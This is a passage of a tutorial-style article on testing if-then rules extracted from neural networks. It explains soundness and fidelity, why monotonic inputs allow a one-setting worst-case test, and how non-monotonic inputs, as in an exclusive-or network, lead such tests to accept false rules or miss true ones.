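# Non-monotonic inputs in multilayer networks and the testing of extracted rules

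## What does it mean to test a rule extracted from a neural network?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples and stores what it has learned as numbers, from hundreds in a small network to billions in a large one. Rule extraction is the attempt to translate those numbers into if-then statements that a person can read. The first method dates from 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found many new methods in the 1990s, then a decline, and renewed interest in recent years.

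Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives validation as the first reason for wanting extracted rules. People who rely on a system for medical diagnosis, for example, want to know how it arrives at its decisions. Rules can also explain a single decision or reveal a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. One could train a more readable model from the start, but on some problems networks predict better. Extracted rules serve these purposes only if they are true of the network, and a false rule can be just as readable as a true one, so someone has to check the rules against the network.

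### A small network

Craven's simplest example has five inputs and one output unit. Each input stands for a yes-or-no feature and takes the value 1 or 0. A connection runs from each input to the output unit, and each connection has a weight: 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 for x₁ to x₅. The weight fixes how hard the input pushes the unit and in which direction, so x₁ pushes it up strongly, x₄ does nothing and x₅ pushes it down. The unit also has a bias, a constant that enters the sum whatever the inputs are, here −9. Together these give the unit's net input:

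net input = 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9

An activation function then converts the net input into the unit's activation, the value that the unit passes on. This example uses a threshold function, which gives an activation of 1 ("on") if the net input is above 0, and 0 ("off") otherwise. Many networks use a smoother function, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−net input)), whose output is always between 0 and 1. Someone must then choose what counts as "on", commonly an activation above 0.5. With that choice, the example would obey the same rules under either function, because the logistic function equals 0.5 exactly when the net input is 0. A network with one output unit per class usually picks the class whose unit has the highest activation, and "on" in a rule then means that the network picks that class.

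A network with only inputs and an output unit can only compare one weighted sum with a cutoff. A multilayer network adds one or more hidden layers between them. Each hidden unit works like the output unit, with its own weights, bias and activation function, but passes its activation to the units of the next layer. The output unit then combines the hidden activations and does not receive the original features directly. The hidden layers let the network represent much more complicated relationships, but they also cause most of the difficulty in testing rules.

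### Rules and free inputs

In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is the input and N(x) is the network's output. The precondition φ depends only on the input, and the conclusion ψ depends only on the output. The rule is true of the network only if the implication holds for every possible x. A rule about a hidden unit has the same form, with that unit's activation in place of N(x).

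One of Craven's rules for the small network is that the output is on if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₅ = 0. The precondition doesn't fix x₃ or x₄, so these are the free inputs. Testing a rule means checking that its conclusion holds for every setting of the free inputs. Here the fixed inputs contribute 6 + 4 − 0 = 10, and the bias lowers this to 1. Turning x₃ on adds 4 and turning x₄ on adds nothing, so the four settings give net inputs of 1, 1, 5 and 5. All four are above 0, so the output is on in every case and the rule is true.

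Dropping the condition on x₅ gives a shorter rule. It would be more useful because it covers more input settings, but it leaves three inputs free and therefore has eight cases. One of them sets x₃ to 0 and x₅ to 1, which gives 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the output is off. This is a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition and violates the conclusion, and a single one is enough to refute the rule. But however many settings agree with the rule, an untried one might still violate it, unless something else is known about the network.

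With k free binary inputs there are 2^k settings: 4 for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and 1,048,576 for twenty. A rule that fixes 3 of a network's 100 inputs leaves 97 free, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁹ settings. A computer testing a billion settings per second would need about five trillion years to try them all. Wurm also allows inputs to be real numbers, so a precondition might require x₁ to lie between 1 and 2. In that case, it is impossible to list all the settings.

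An extraction method also has to test many candidate rules. A rule's precondition can require each input to be 1, require it to be 0, or leave it free, so n binary inputs allow 3^n preconditions. That is 243 for the small network and about 3.5 billion for a network with twenty inputs.

The crudest way to test a rule is to try every setting of the free inputs. If every input pushes the output in a fixed direction, one run at the least favourable setting of the free inputs is enough (the worst-case test). Testing is harder for networks in general. Wurm proves that checking a rule is co-NP-complete for two common activation functions, so no known algorithm is fast on every network that uses them.

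Wurm also writes that he knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules. This seems too strong, since Craven describes two methods from the 1990s that accept a rule only after proving it. But many extraction methods rely on random search and approximation, which don't guarantee that the extracted rules are true.

### Sound, complete and faithful

An extraction method normally returns a set of rules. The method is sound if every rule it returns is true of the network, and complete if its rules cover everything the network does. Fidelity measures the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree.

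The small network shows how these come apart. Craven gives three rules for "on":

- x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1
- x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₅ = 0
- x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₅ = 0

The network has 32 possible inputs and is on for 8 of them. The three rules cover exactly those 8. If inputs that no rule covers count as "off", the rules and the network agree on all 32, so fidelity is 100%.

Suppose a method misses the last rule. The rules it returns are all true, but 2 of the 8 "on" cases have no rule, so fidelity falls to 30 out of 32, or 93.75%. Suppose instead that a method finds all three rules but drops x₅ = 0 from the middle one. Every "on" case then has a rule, but the shortened rule is wrong on 2 inputs where the network is off, so fidelity is again 93.75%. The same score can therefore belong to a set of true rules that misses some cases or to a set that contains a false rule, and the difference matters considerably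 to someone who wants to rely on one particular rule.

The score also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Craven, like most researchers, measures fidelity on a test set, a sample of examples held back from training. If neither of the 2 inputs that refute the shortened rule is in that sample, the flawed rule set scores 100%.

Papers use the terms "fidelity" and "completeness" differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define completeness as the share of input examples that the rules cover. Wurm avoids both terms because other authors often use them for agreement with the training data. Accuracy compares the rules with the correct answers, so a rule that matches the network perfectly can still be inaccurate if the network is wrong.

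Testing extracted rules can involve both proving that the extraction method is sound and measuring the rules' fidelity to the network. In *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) prove that their method is sound and complete for a restricted class of networks they call regular. For networks in general they claim only soundness, and they report very high fidelity from experiments.

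### Methods that open the network and methods that do not

A decompositional method extracts rules for single units or subnetworks and then combines them. Craven, who calls this the local approach, illustrates it with a network of five inputs, three hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit is on when x₁ and x₂ are on, the second when x₂, x₃ and x₄ are on, and the third when x₅ is on. The output is on when at least one hidden unit is on. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule gives three rules that link the inputs directly to the output.

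The advantage of this method is that each test involves only one unit and its direct connections. But it treats every hidden unit as either on or off, and Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between. Suppose an output unit has a bias of −5 and a weight of 10 from each of two hidden units. If both hidden activations are 0, the net input is −5 and the output is off. If both are 0.4, the method still counts them as off, but the net input is 10 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.4 − 5 = 3 and the output is on. So the rule "both hidden units off, therefore output off" can fail for the real unit even though it holds for the idealised one.

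A pedagogical method uses only the inputs and outputs of the whole network. It runs the network on chosen inputs, records the outputs and learns rules from these labelled examples. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) traces the approach to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik and its name to a 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. Because such a method does not use the network's weights, it works on any kind of model, but it cannot inspect them to find out how the network would respond to untried inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add an "eclectic" group of methods, which examine the inside of the network but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

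### Four meanings of "monotonic"

Whether a rule is easy to test depends largely on whether the network is monotonic, and the literature uses that word in four ways.

One sense of "non-monotonic" comes from logic and does not concern weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes formal systems for conclusions that a reasoner may withdraw when given more information. For example, a reasoner may conclude that an animal flies because it is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. Garcez and colleagues use this sense when they say that their method captures "nonmonotonic rules". A rule in the strict sense defined above allows no such exceptions. Adding a condition to the precondition of a true rule only removes cases from the test, so the longer rule must also be true. This holds for any network, however erratically its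 output responds to its inputs.

An activation function is monotonic if a higher net input never produces a lower activation. The threshold and logistic functions are both monotonic. But this property only relates the activation to the net input, which combines all the inputs.

A unit is monotonic in its direct inputs if increasing any one of them can change its activation in only one direction. A unit with fixed weights and a monotonic activation function has this property, and the sign of each weight gives the direction. In the small network, x₅ has a weight of −4, so turning it on can never switch the output on, whatever the other four inputs are. Hidden and output units are both monotonic in this way with respect to the layer just below them.

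A network is monotonic in its external inputs if its final output is monotonic in each of them. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) defines monotonicity for one input at a time. A function f is non-decreasing in xᵢ if raising xᵢ never lowers f, whatever values the other inputs are held at. It is non-increasing in xᵢ if raising xᵢ never raises f under the same condition. An input is non-monotonic if f is neither, so that raising the input increases the output in some contexts and decreases it in others.

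This property of the whole network is the one that matters for testing extracted rules, and neither a monotonic activation function nor units that are monotonic in their direct inputs can guarantee it. In the small network the distinction makes no difference, because the output unit's direct inputs are the external inputs. With a hidden layer, an external input may raise one hidden unit that pushes the output up and another that pushes it down. Each unit still responds to each of its direct inputs in a fixed direction, but whether the external input raises or lowers the output overall can depend on the values of the other inputs.

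At least one early method, an algorithm by Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia (1994), overlooked this. As Craven describes it, the algorithm uses the signs of the weights along each path to the output to decide whether an input counts for or against a class. It assumes that each input always counts in the same direction, so Craven warns that its rules may only roughly approximate the network.

Designers can make a network monotonic. The simplest method, described by Sartor and colleagues, is to use monotonic activation functions and prohibit negative weights, so that no path through the network can counteract another. Monotonicity is also useful outside neural networks. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study systems that change over time, such as traffic networks. They point out that when a system preserves order, many questions about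 all of its states reduce to questions about the extreme ones.

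## Why is a rule easy to test when every input pushes in one direction?

An example is a unit with four binary inputs that is on when 3a + 2b − 2c − d is at least 2.5. Turning on a or b can only raise the sum, and turning on c or d can only lower it. The rule that the unit is on whenever a = 1 and c = 0 leaves b and d free. The setting least favourable to "on" is b = 0 and d = 1, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. This is below 2.5, so the unit is off and the rule is false.

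Adding one more condition makes the rule true. If the rule also requires b to be 1, only d is free, and the lowest possible sum is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. If it instead requires d to be 0, only b is free, and the lowest possible sum is 3. Each test takes one calculation, however many cases the rule covers.

### Why one setting is enough

For any such unit, the weighted sum splits into a fixed part F, from the inputs that the precondition fixes, and one term wᵢxᵢ for each free input. Suppose xᵢ can lie anywhere from lᵢ to uᵢ. If wᵢ is positive, its term is smallest at lᵢ. If wᵢ is negative, its term is smallest at uᵢ. No free input affects another input's term, so all the terms can take their smallest values at once:

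lowest sum = F + Σ wᵢlᵢ (free inputs with wᵢ > 0) + Σ wᵢuᵢ (free inputs with wᵢ < 0)

If the lowest sum reaches the threshold, so does every other sum, and the rule is true. If it doesn't, the setting that produced it is a counterexample, and the rule is false. This worst-case test also works for real-valued inputs, because only the two ends of each range matter. When a rule leaves 97 binary inputs free, the test chooses a value for each one and computes a single sum, instead of running the network about 1.6 × 10²⁹ times.

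A rule that concludes "off" needs the opposite check, that the highest possible sum stays below the threshold. For example, the unit above is off whenever a = 0, because the highest possible sum is then 2, when b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0.

The proof assumes that the free inputs can vary independently, and sometimes they can't. Networks that read DNA often use four inputs for each position, one per letter, and exactly one of the four is on. The worst-case setting might turn on two letters at the same position. Any rule that passes the test is still true, but the test might reject a rule that fails only on inputs that never occur.

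### Unknown inputs

An input that nobody has measured yet can be treated like a free input. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, applies this idea in MACIE, a program that draws conclusions from a trained network. He demonstrates it on a fault-diagnosis problem at an imaginary lemonade factory, where the gauges are unreliable and the staff don't always read them. MACIE justifies its conclusions with if-then rules, although the network itself contains none.

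Gallant works through a small case with three output units, where the unit with the highest sum wins. Inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, and an unknown input counts as 0 until it is known. Only the second of three inputs is known, and the sums so far are 1, −3 and 4, so the third output leads the second by 7. The first input's weights to these two outputs are 2 and 3, and the third input's are −5 and −4, so each input can change the lead by at most 1. Together they can reduce the lead by at most 2, so MACIE can rule out the second output.

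The first output trails by 3 but can still win, because the third input has a weight of 5 to it and −4 to the leader and so could change the gap by 9. MACIE therefore prompts the user for the third input. Whatever the remaining input is, the first output wins if the answer is "true" and the third output wins if it is "false".

The worst-case test also applies to the difference between two weighted sums, because that difference is itself a weighted sum. Each of its weights is the difference between two of the original weights. So when a network has one output per class and no hidden layer, checking whether one class always has a higher output than another is no harder than checking whether a single unit is always on.

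### The search for rules that pass

Even when each rule is quick to test, we still have to decide which rules to try. Knowing the direction of each input helps here too. The worst-case test already sets d to 1 when d is free, so adding the condition d = 1 can't make a failing rule pass, but adding d = 0 could. As Craven explains, each input then has two options, its helpful value or no condition, instead of three. This cuts the number of possible preconditions from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from about 3.5 billion to about a million for a unit with twenty inputs.

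The sizes of the weights help as well. With all four inputs free, the lowest sum in the example is −3, so a true rule has to make up 5.5 to reach the threshold of 2.5. Requiring a = 1 adds 3, requiring b = 1 or c = 0 adds 2, and requiring d = 0 adds 1. The two largest add only 5, so no rule with two conditions can be true, and a search can skip the other pairs without testing them. Three of the four possible triples reach 5.5, and these are the shortest true rules for "on":

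- a = 1, b = 1, c = 0
- a = 1, b = 1, d = 0
- a = 1, c = 0, d = 0

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, use the name SUBSET for methods that search in this way for sets of connections strong enough to turn a unit on. Their own version first finds sets of positive weights whose sum exceeds the threshold, then, for each one, finds the smallest sets of negative weights that could bring the sum back down. In the example, a alone gives 3, which is 0.5 above the threshold. Either c or d can cancel that surplus, so the rule must require both to be off. With a and b together the surplus is 2.5, which only c and d together can cancel, so the rule must require that they are not both on. The result is equivalent to the three rules above.

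Towell and Shavlik keep the search manageable by limiting how many sets of each kind it may collect. If the search misses a positive set, the extracted rules may not cover some "on" cases, but if it misses a negative set, it can produce a false rule. For example, if it starts from a and stops after finding that c can turn the unit off, it returns "a = 1 and c = 0", the rule that failed at the beginning of this section.

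Other methods limit the number of conditions in a rule. Fu (1991) introduced one of these, the KT algorithm, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*. It extracts both confirming rules, which conclude that something is the case, and disconfirming rules, which conclude that it is not. Fu reports success using it to detect wind shear with infrared sensors. *Understanding the data*, an overview of extraction methods, classifies KT as a local method that restricts the depth of its search and uses the weights to narrow it further. With twenty inputs and at most three conditions, there are only 1,351 candidates, but the method misses every rule that needs four or more conditions. For one of the DNA problems that Towell and Shavlik studied, a safe limit could have required considering more than 100,000 sets.

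Some early methods also used a weaker test. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, as Craven describes it, first turns on the inputs that a rule requires to be on and turns all the others off. It then also turns on the inputs that the rule requires to be off. If the network outputs "yes" the first time and "no" the second, the method accepts the rule. In the example, the two sums for "a = 1 and c = 0" are 3 and 1, so the method would accept this rule even though it is false. It never tries d = 1, because it sets free inputs to 0 rather than to their least favourable values.

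None of these shortcuts makes the search fast in general. Craven cites a result by Sethi and Yoo that the number of candidates visited in a search ordered by weight can still grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n. Sometimes the list of true rules is also very long. If a unit has twenty equal positive weights and is on when at least ten inputs are on, every choice of ten inputs gives a true rule that cannot be shortened. Each of these rules is quick to test, but a complete list must include all 184,756 of them.

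### M-of-N rules

A person would describe that last unit in one line by saying that it is on if at least 10 of the 20 inputs are on. Towell and Shavlik built their second method around statements of this form, "at least M of these N conditions hold". The method relies on connections with similar weights being interchangeable.

In an earlier paper, Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the method on a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the weights are close to 6.1 and four are close to 1.1. The method has six steps:

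1. Group connections with similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit is on.
4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count with a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule where possible.

Step 3 applies worst-case reasoning to whole groups of weights. With one large weight and all four small ones, the sum is 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, so the unit is off. With two large weights and no small ones, the sum is 12.2, so the unit is on. The small weights never change the result, so the rule becomes "at least 2 of these 3 inputs". In harder cases, the method also removes any group that it can switch off without changing the unit's response to any training example. This doesn't prove that the group is unnecessary, because an input outside the training set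 might depend on it. Averaging the weights and retraining the thresholds also change the network, so the final rules may be exact for the simplified network but wrong for the original.

In return, the method is much faster. Towell and Shavlik estimate that its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. But the method needs weights that already fall into groups. Their networks started from hand-written rules, which a program called KBANN converted into initial weights, and these weights were loosely clustered after training. They warn in the earlier paper that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. Craven and Shavlik later extended the method to ordinary networks by changing training to encourage clustering.

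### How well did the extracted rules match the networks?

Towell and Shavlik compared the two methods on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. They had 106 examples, each 57 letters long, and a network with 228 inputs. The second was to find splice junctions, using 1,000 examples of 60 letters each. To make a protein, a cell copies a gene into RNA and then cuts some stretches out of the copy. Splice junctions are the points in the gene where those stretches begin and end. Towell and Shavlik measured how often the rules agreed with the network, both on all the training examples and on only those that the network got wrong.

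| Problem and measure | SUBSET | M-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, all examples | 87% | 99% |
| Promoters, network wrong | 24% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, all examples | 86% | 93% |
| Splice junctions, network wrong | 38% | 31% |

The M-of-N rules had higher fidelity on both problems, and there were far fewer of them. SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. The M-of-N method extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections, though several of these still contained weighted counts. Towell and Shavlik shortened SUBSET's output for the same network until it fitted on a page, and the shortened rules had an error rate of about 25%.

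The M-of-N rules were also accurate on new examples. For promoters, they were significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules and those of three methods that learn rules without a network. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the network's. For splice junctions, they matched the network and two of the other methods, while SUBSET's rules were much less accurate.

However, the results are less reassuring for examples that the network got wrong. On promoters, the M-of-N rules repeated only 10% of the network's mistakes. They gave the correct answer in the other 90%, because there are only two possible answers. This helps someone who wants good predictions, but someone who reads the rules to find out where the network fails would miss most of its failures. In earlier tests, the promoter rules were more accurate than the networks. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to rule extraction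 removing details that the networks had fitted too closely to the training data.

SUBSET has low fidelity despite using an exact test, partly because its search is limited. Another reason is that the test is exact only for units whose inputs are fully on or off, and errors can build up when a method joins the rules for separate units.

### Any classifier that is monotonic

The proof for a single unit used its weights only to find which way each input pushes, so anyone who already knows the directions doesn't need the weights. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use this to extract rules without access to the inside of the classifier. Their method works for any classifier in which raising an input never lowers the predicted class, provided that the classes have an order, such as grades from F to A, and every input has a lowest and a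 highest value. An input that always pushes downwards also fits if its scale is reversed.

In the example, a classifier predicts a student's grade from marks between 0 and 10 for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R). The score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R. A score of at least 9 earns an A, 7 a B, 5 a C, 4 a D and 2 an E. One student has Q = 10, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 0, which gives a score of 9.5 and an A. The aim is to find a short rule that guarantees this grade.

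The algorithm keeps two copies of the student's marks, a lower one and an upper one. It frees one mark at a time by setting it to 0 in the lower copy and 10 in the upper copy, then runs the classifier on both. If the two grades agree, the mark stays free. If they differ, the algorithm restores the original mark in both copies.

| Mark freed | Lower copy (Q, X, H, R) | Grade | Upper copy (Q, X, H, R) | Grade | Result |
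|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0, 10, 5, 0 | C | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | restore |
| X | 10, 0, 5, 0 | E | 10, 10, 5, 0 | A | restore |
| H | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 0 | A | keep free |
| R | 10, 10, 0, 0 | A | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A | keep free |

The rule is that a student with Q = 10 and X = 10 gets an A, whatever the other two marks are. Any such student has marks between those of the lower and upper copies. Raising marks never lowers the grade, so the student's grade also lies between the copies' grades. If those two grades are equal, every such student gets that grade. If they differ, at least one copy has a different grade from the original student and is therefore a counterexample. Two runs are generally necessary because a prediction can change in either direction. An A can only change downwards, so the lower run alone would have been enough here, just as one run is enough for a unit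 that is either on or off.

The grade formula also shows that a classifier can be easy to test without being a simple weighted sum. Homework makes no difference if the project mark is 10, but it can change the grade if the project mark is 0. The two inputs interact, since the effect of one depends on the other. But more homework never lowers the grade, which is all the test requires.

The final rule contains no unnecessary conditions, because if freeing a mark changed the grade when few others were free, it would still do so with more of them free. But there may be several such rules, and which one the algorithm finds depends on the order of its steps. Suppose the student also had R = 10. Starting with the quiz, the algorithm would free Q, X and H and return the rule "R = 10". Starting with the project, it would free R and then return "Q = 10 and X = 10".

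Finding one rule takes two runs per input, but finding all of them is much harder. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether a monotonic classifier with N inputs has at least ⌊N/2⌋ + 1 such rules for a given prediction is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm is known. They list the rules using a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. This worked well in their experiments, where running the classifiers took over 99% of the time.

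They also compared their method with Anchor, a popular program that finds rules by sampling. On a bankruptcy dataset, their method needed 24 runs of the classifier on average and Anchor needed 1,217. On a medical dataset, the figures were 16 and 2,967. The rules were about equally short, but Anchor's had counterexamples for 64.1% of the cases in the first dataset and 18.8% in the second. Both classifiers were monotonic in every input. A network with a hidden layer is not automatically monotonic, and without monotonicity, two equal predictions at the ends would not prove anything about the inputs in between.

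## How can the same input raise a unit in one context and lower it in another?

*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?* (Wang, Powell and colleagues, 2022) explains why a network needs negative weights using the example of a deer that has to tell edible leaves from toxic ones. Red leaves are edible if they are straight and toxic if they are curved, and the reverse is true of green leaves. The worst-case test goes wrong here because it needs the colour least favourable to "edible", which is green for a straight leaf but red for a curved one.

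Let x₁ = 1 mean that a leaf is red and x₂ = 1 that it is curved. A leaf is then edible if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. This function is called exclusive-or. A network with two hidden units can compute it, but a single unit with fixed weights and a monotonic activation function cannot, because each input can only raise or only lower that unit's activation.

### A network that computes exclusive-or

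The network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, all using threshold functions:

- h₁ is on if 2x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 1.
- h₂ is on if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5.
- y is on if h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5.

Unit h₁ is on if at least one input is on, and h₂ is on only if both are. The output is on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | off | off |
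| 0 | 1 | on | off | on |
| 1 | 0 | on | off | on |
| 1 | 1 | on | on | off |

If x₁ is off, turning on x₂ turns on h₁, which turns on y. If x₁ is on, h₁ is already on and x₂ can't affect it, so turning on x₂ turns on only h₂, which turns y off. x₂ therefore affects y through two hidden units with opposite effects, and x₁ determines which of them x₂ turns on.

The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. For x₂, the path through h₁ has a weight of 2 × 1 = 2, and the path through h₂ has a weight of 1 × (−1) = −1. Two negative weights make a positive path, because the input raises the output by turning off a unit that was lowering it.

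### The effect of an input as a sum over paths

With a smooth activation function, we can write the effect of an input as a formula. Let wⱼᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, vⱼ the weight from that hidden unit to the output, and s the activation function of the hidden units. For a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output's net input changes as xᵢ rises:

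effect of xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ · s′(netⱼ) · wⱼᵢ

Here netⱼ is the net input of hidden unit j, and s′(netⱼ) is the slope of the activation function at that point. If the output unit has its own increasing activation function, that function's slope multiplies the whole sum but can't reverse the sum's sign.

Each term belongs to one path. The weights vⱼ and wⱼᵢ stay the same in every context, so only the slope varies. The slope is never negative, so it can't change a term's sign, but it determines how much each path contributes. A hidden unit far from its midpoint barely responds to changes in its input, because the slope of the logistic function falls from 0.25 at a net input of 0 to about 0.018 at ±4 and about 0.0025 at ±6.

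To see how the slopes matter, suppose h₁ and h₂ are logistic units with net inputs of 8x₁ + 8x₂ − 4 and 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 6. The network still computes exclusive-or if y is on whenever h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.5. The path weights for x₂ are now 8 through h₁ and −4 through h₂.

| Context | Slope of h₁ | Slope of h₂ | Effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0025 | 8 × 0.0177 − 4 × 0.0025 = +0.13 |
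| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 0.0177 | 0.1050 | 8 × 0.0177 − 4 × 0.1050 = −0.28 |

Turning on x₁ moves the net input of h₁ from −4 to 4, which leaves the slope of h₁ unchanged. But it also makes the slope of h₂ about 43 times as large, so the negative path now outweighs the positive one.

*NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) gives the corresponding formula for any number of layers, which multiplies the weights and slopes layer by layer. The result is again a sum over paths, and in a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, every input has a million paths to the output. In transformers, attention is another source of reversals, because the inputs help to set the attention weights.

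### When an input is certain to be monotonic

If all the path weights vⱼwⱼᵢ for an input have the same sign, every term in the sum has that sign or is zero, so the input is monotonic whatever the other inputs are. This is also true for threshold units, although their slope is zero almost everywhere. Raising xᵢ either moves a hidden activation in the direction of wⱼᵢ or leaves it unchanged. Any resulting change in the output's net input has the sign of vⱼwⱼᵢ, which is the same for every hidden unit on a path from the input.

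An input is monotonic if all its paths to the output have the same sign, but it can also be monotonic when the signs differ. Suppose two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, and output weights of 3 and −1. Their slopes are always equal, so the pair acts like one unit with an output weight of 2, and the negative path never outweighs the positive one. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) gives an even simpler example, a network that has negative weights but always outputs 1. Opposing paths therefore show only that an input might be non-monotonic.

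### Estimating an input's direction

Many methods nevertheless give each input a single direction or score. One adds up the path weights, so positive and negative paths can cancel. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* credits this method to Olden and colleagues (2004), who found that it recovered the importance of inputs in simulated data better than an older method by Garson, which uses absolute values and so discards the direction.

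For x₂ in the original exclusive-or network, the sum is 2 − 1 = +1. This would be the true effect if every hidden unit always responded with a slope of 1. But *Connection weights method*, the documentation of another R package, explains that the calculation uses neither the input data nor the activation functions. The result is therefore the same in every context. The package also has a local version, which multiplies the sum by the input's value. When both inputs are on, this version still gives +1 for x₂, even though turning x₂ off would turn y on.

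Another approach is to flip an input and watch the output. Starting from (0, 0), turning on x₂ turns on y, which is consistent with the positive effect implied by the path weights. But starting from (1, 0), turning on x₂ turns off y. In a network with twenty binary inputs, the other nineteen can form 524,288 contexts, and a reversal might occur in only a few of them.

Averaging over contexts can hide the reversal completely. A partial dependence plot shows the average output for each value of one input. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that these plots can mislead when inputs interact. If all four input combinations in the exclusive-or network are equally common, the average output is 0.5 whether x₂ is on or off, so the plot is flat, as if x₂ had no effect.

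Pizarroso and colleagues prefer to calculate the derivative at every example in a dataset, which can reveal both signs if the dataset includes both contexts. But they also summarise the derivatives by measures such as the mean, which again gives a single sign for both contexts. In the smooth exclusive-or network, the mean effect of x₂ over the four inputs is −0.21, while its path weights add up to +4. These summaries have opposite signs, and neither sign is right in every context.

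Craven points out that one usually can't determine a feature's effect in isolation, because "this effect may be mediated by the values of other features". Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia's algorithm labels each input as evidence for a class, evidence against it or neutral, and none of these labels fits x₂.

### False rules that pass the worst-case test

Suppose a method has labelled x₂ as positive, because of either its path weights or the trial at (0, 0). The method then tests the rule that y is on whenever x₁ = 1. Only x₂ is free, so the method sets it to 0, supposedly its least favourable value. The network is on at (1, 0), so the method accepts the rule. But when x₁ = 1, 0 is the most favourable value of x₂. The network is off at (1, 1), so the rule is false.

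The path weights and the trial flip give x₁ a positive label too, because the network treats both inputs the same way. The table shows the test's results for five rules using these labels.

| Rule | Setting tried (x₁, x₂) | Output | Verdict | Is the rule true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, so y is on | (1, 0) | on | accept | no |
| x₁ = 1, so y is off | (1, 1) | off | accept | no |
| y is always off | (1, 1) | off | accept | no |
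| x₁ = 0, so y is on | (0, 0) | off | reject | no |
| x₁ = 0, so y is off | (0, 1) | on | reject | no |

The test accepts both the rule that y is on whenever x₁ = 1 and the contradictory rule that y is off whenever x₁ = 1. It gives the right answer for both rules that require x₁ = 0, because x₂ raises y in that context.

A test could work out the direction of x₂ separately for each precondition. When x₁ = 1, turning on x₂ can only lower the output, so this test would reject both of the contradictory rules. It wouldn't help with the rule that y is always off, because that rule leaves both inputs free and the least favourable value of each depends on the other. Testing only the lowest and highest settings, as one can for a monotonic classifier, would also fail to reject this rule, because the output is off at both (0, 0) and (1, 1) but on at (0, 1) and (1, 0).

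### True rules that get lost

If the worst-case test runs the whole network on a permitted input, any failure it finds is a real counterexample to the rule. Wrong labels can therefore make the test accept a false rule, but not reject a true one.

However, a method that applies worst-case reasoning to each unit separately can reject a true rule. Consider another small network:

- h₁ is on if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5.
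- h₂ is on if x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5.
- y is on if h₁ + h₂ is at least 0.5.

If x₁ is on, only h₁ is on when x₂ is on, and only h₂ is on when x₂ is off. If x₁ is off, both hidden units are off. The output y therefore always equals x₁, so the rule that y is on whenever x₁ is on is true.

A unit-by-unit test sets x₂ to 0, the least favourable value for h₁, and finds that h₁ can be off. It then sets x₂ to 1, the least favourable value for h₂, and finds that h₂ can be off too. If the test combines these results, it rejects the rule as though both units could be off together, but that would require x₂ to be 0 and 1 at the same time. The method might still find two longer rules, "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" and "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0", without detecting that x₂ is irrelevant. The network is monotonic in x₂ despite its opposing paths, because x₂ never changes the output.

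A search that relies on the labels can also miss true rules because it never tests them. When it looks for "on" rules, it either requires a positive input to be 1 or leaves it free, but never requires it to be 0. The exclusive-or network has two true rules for "on", "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0" and "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1". Each requires an input labelled positive to be 0, so the search never tests either. It returns "x₁ = 1" and "x₂ = 1", which are both false. Together they match the network on three of the four input combinations, so their fidelity is 75%.

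### Networks without negative weights

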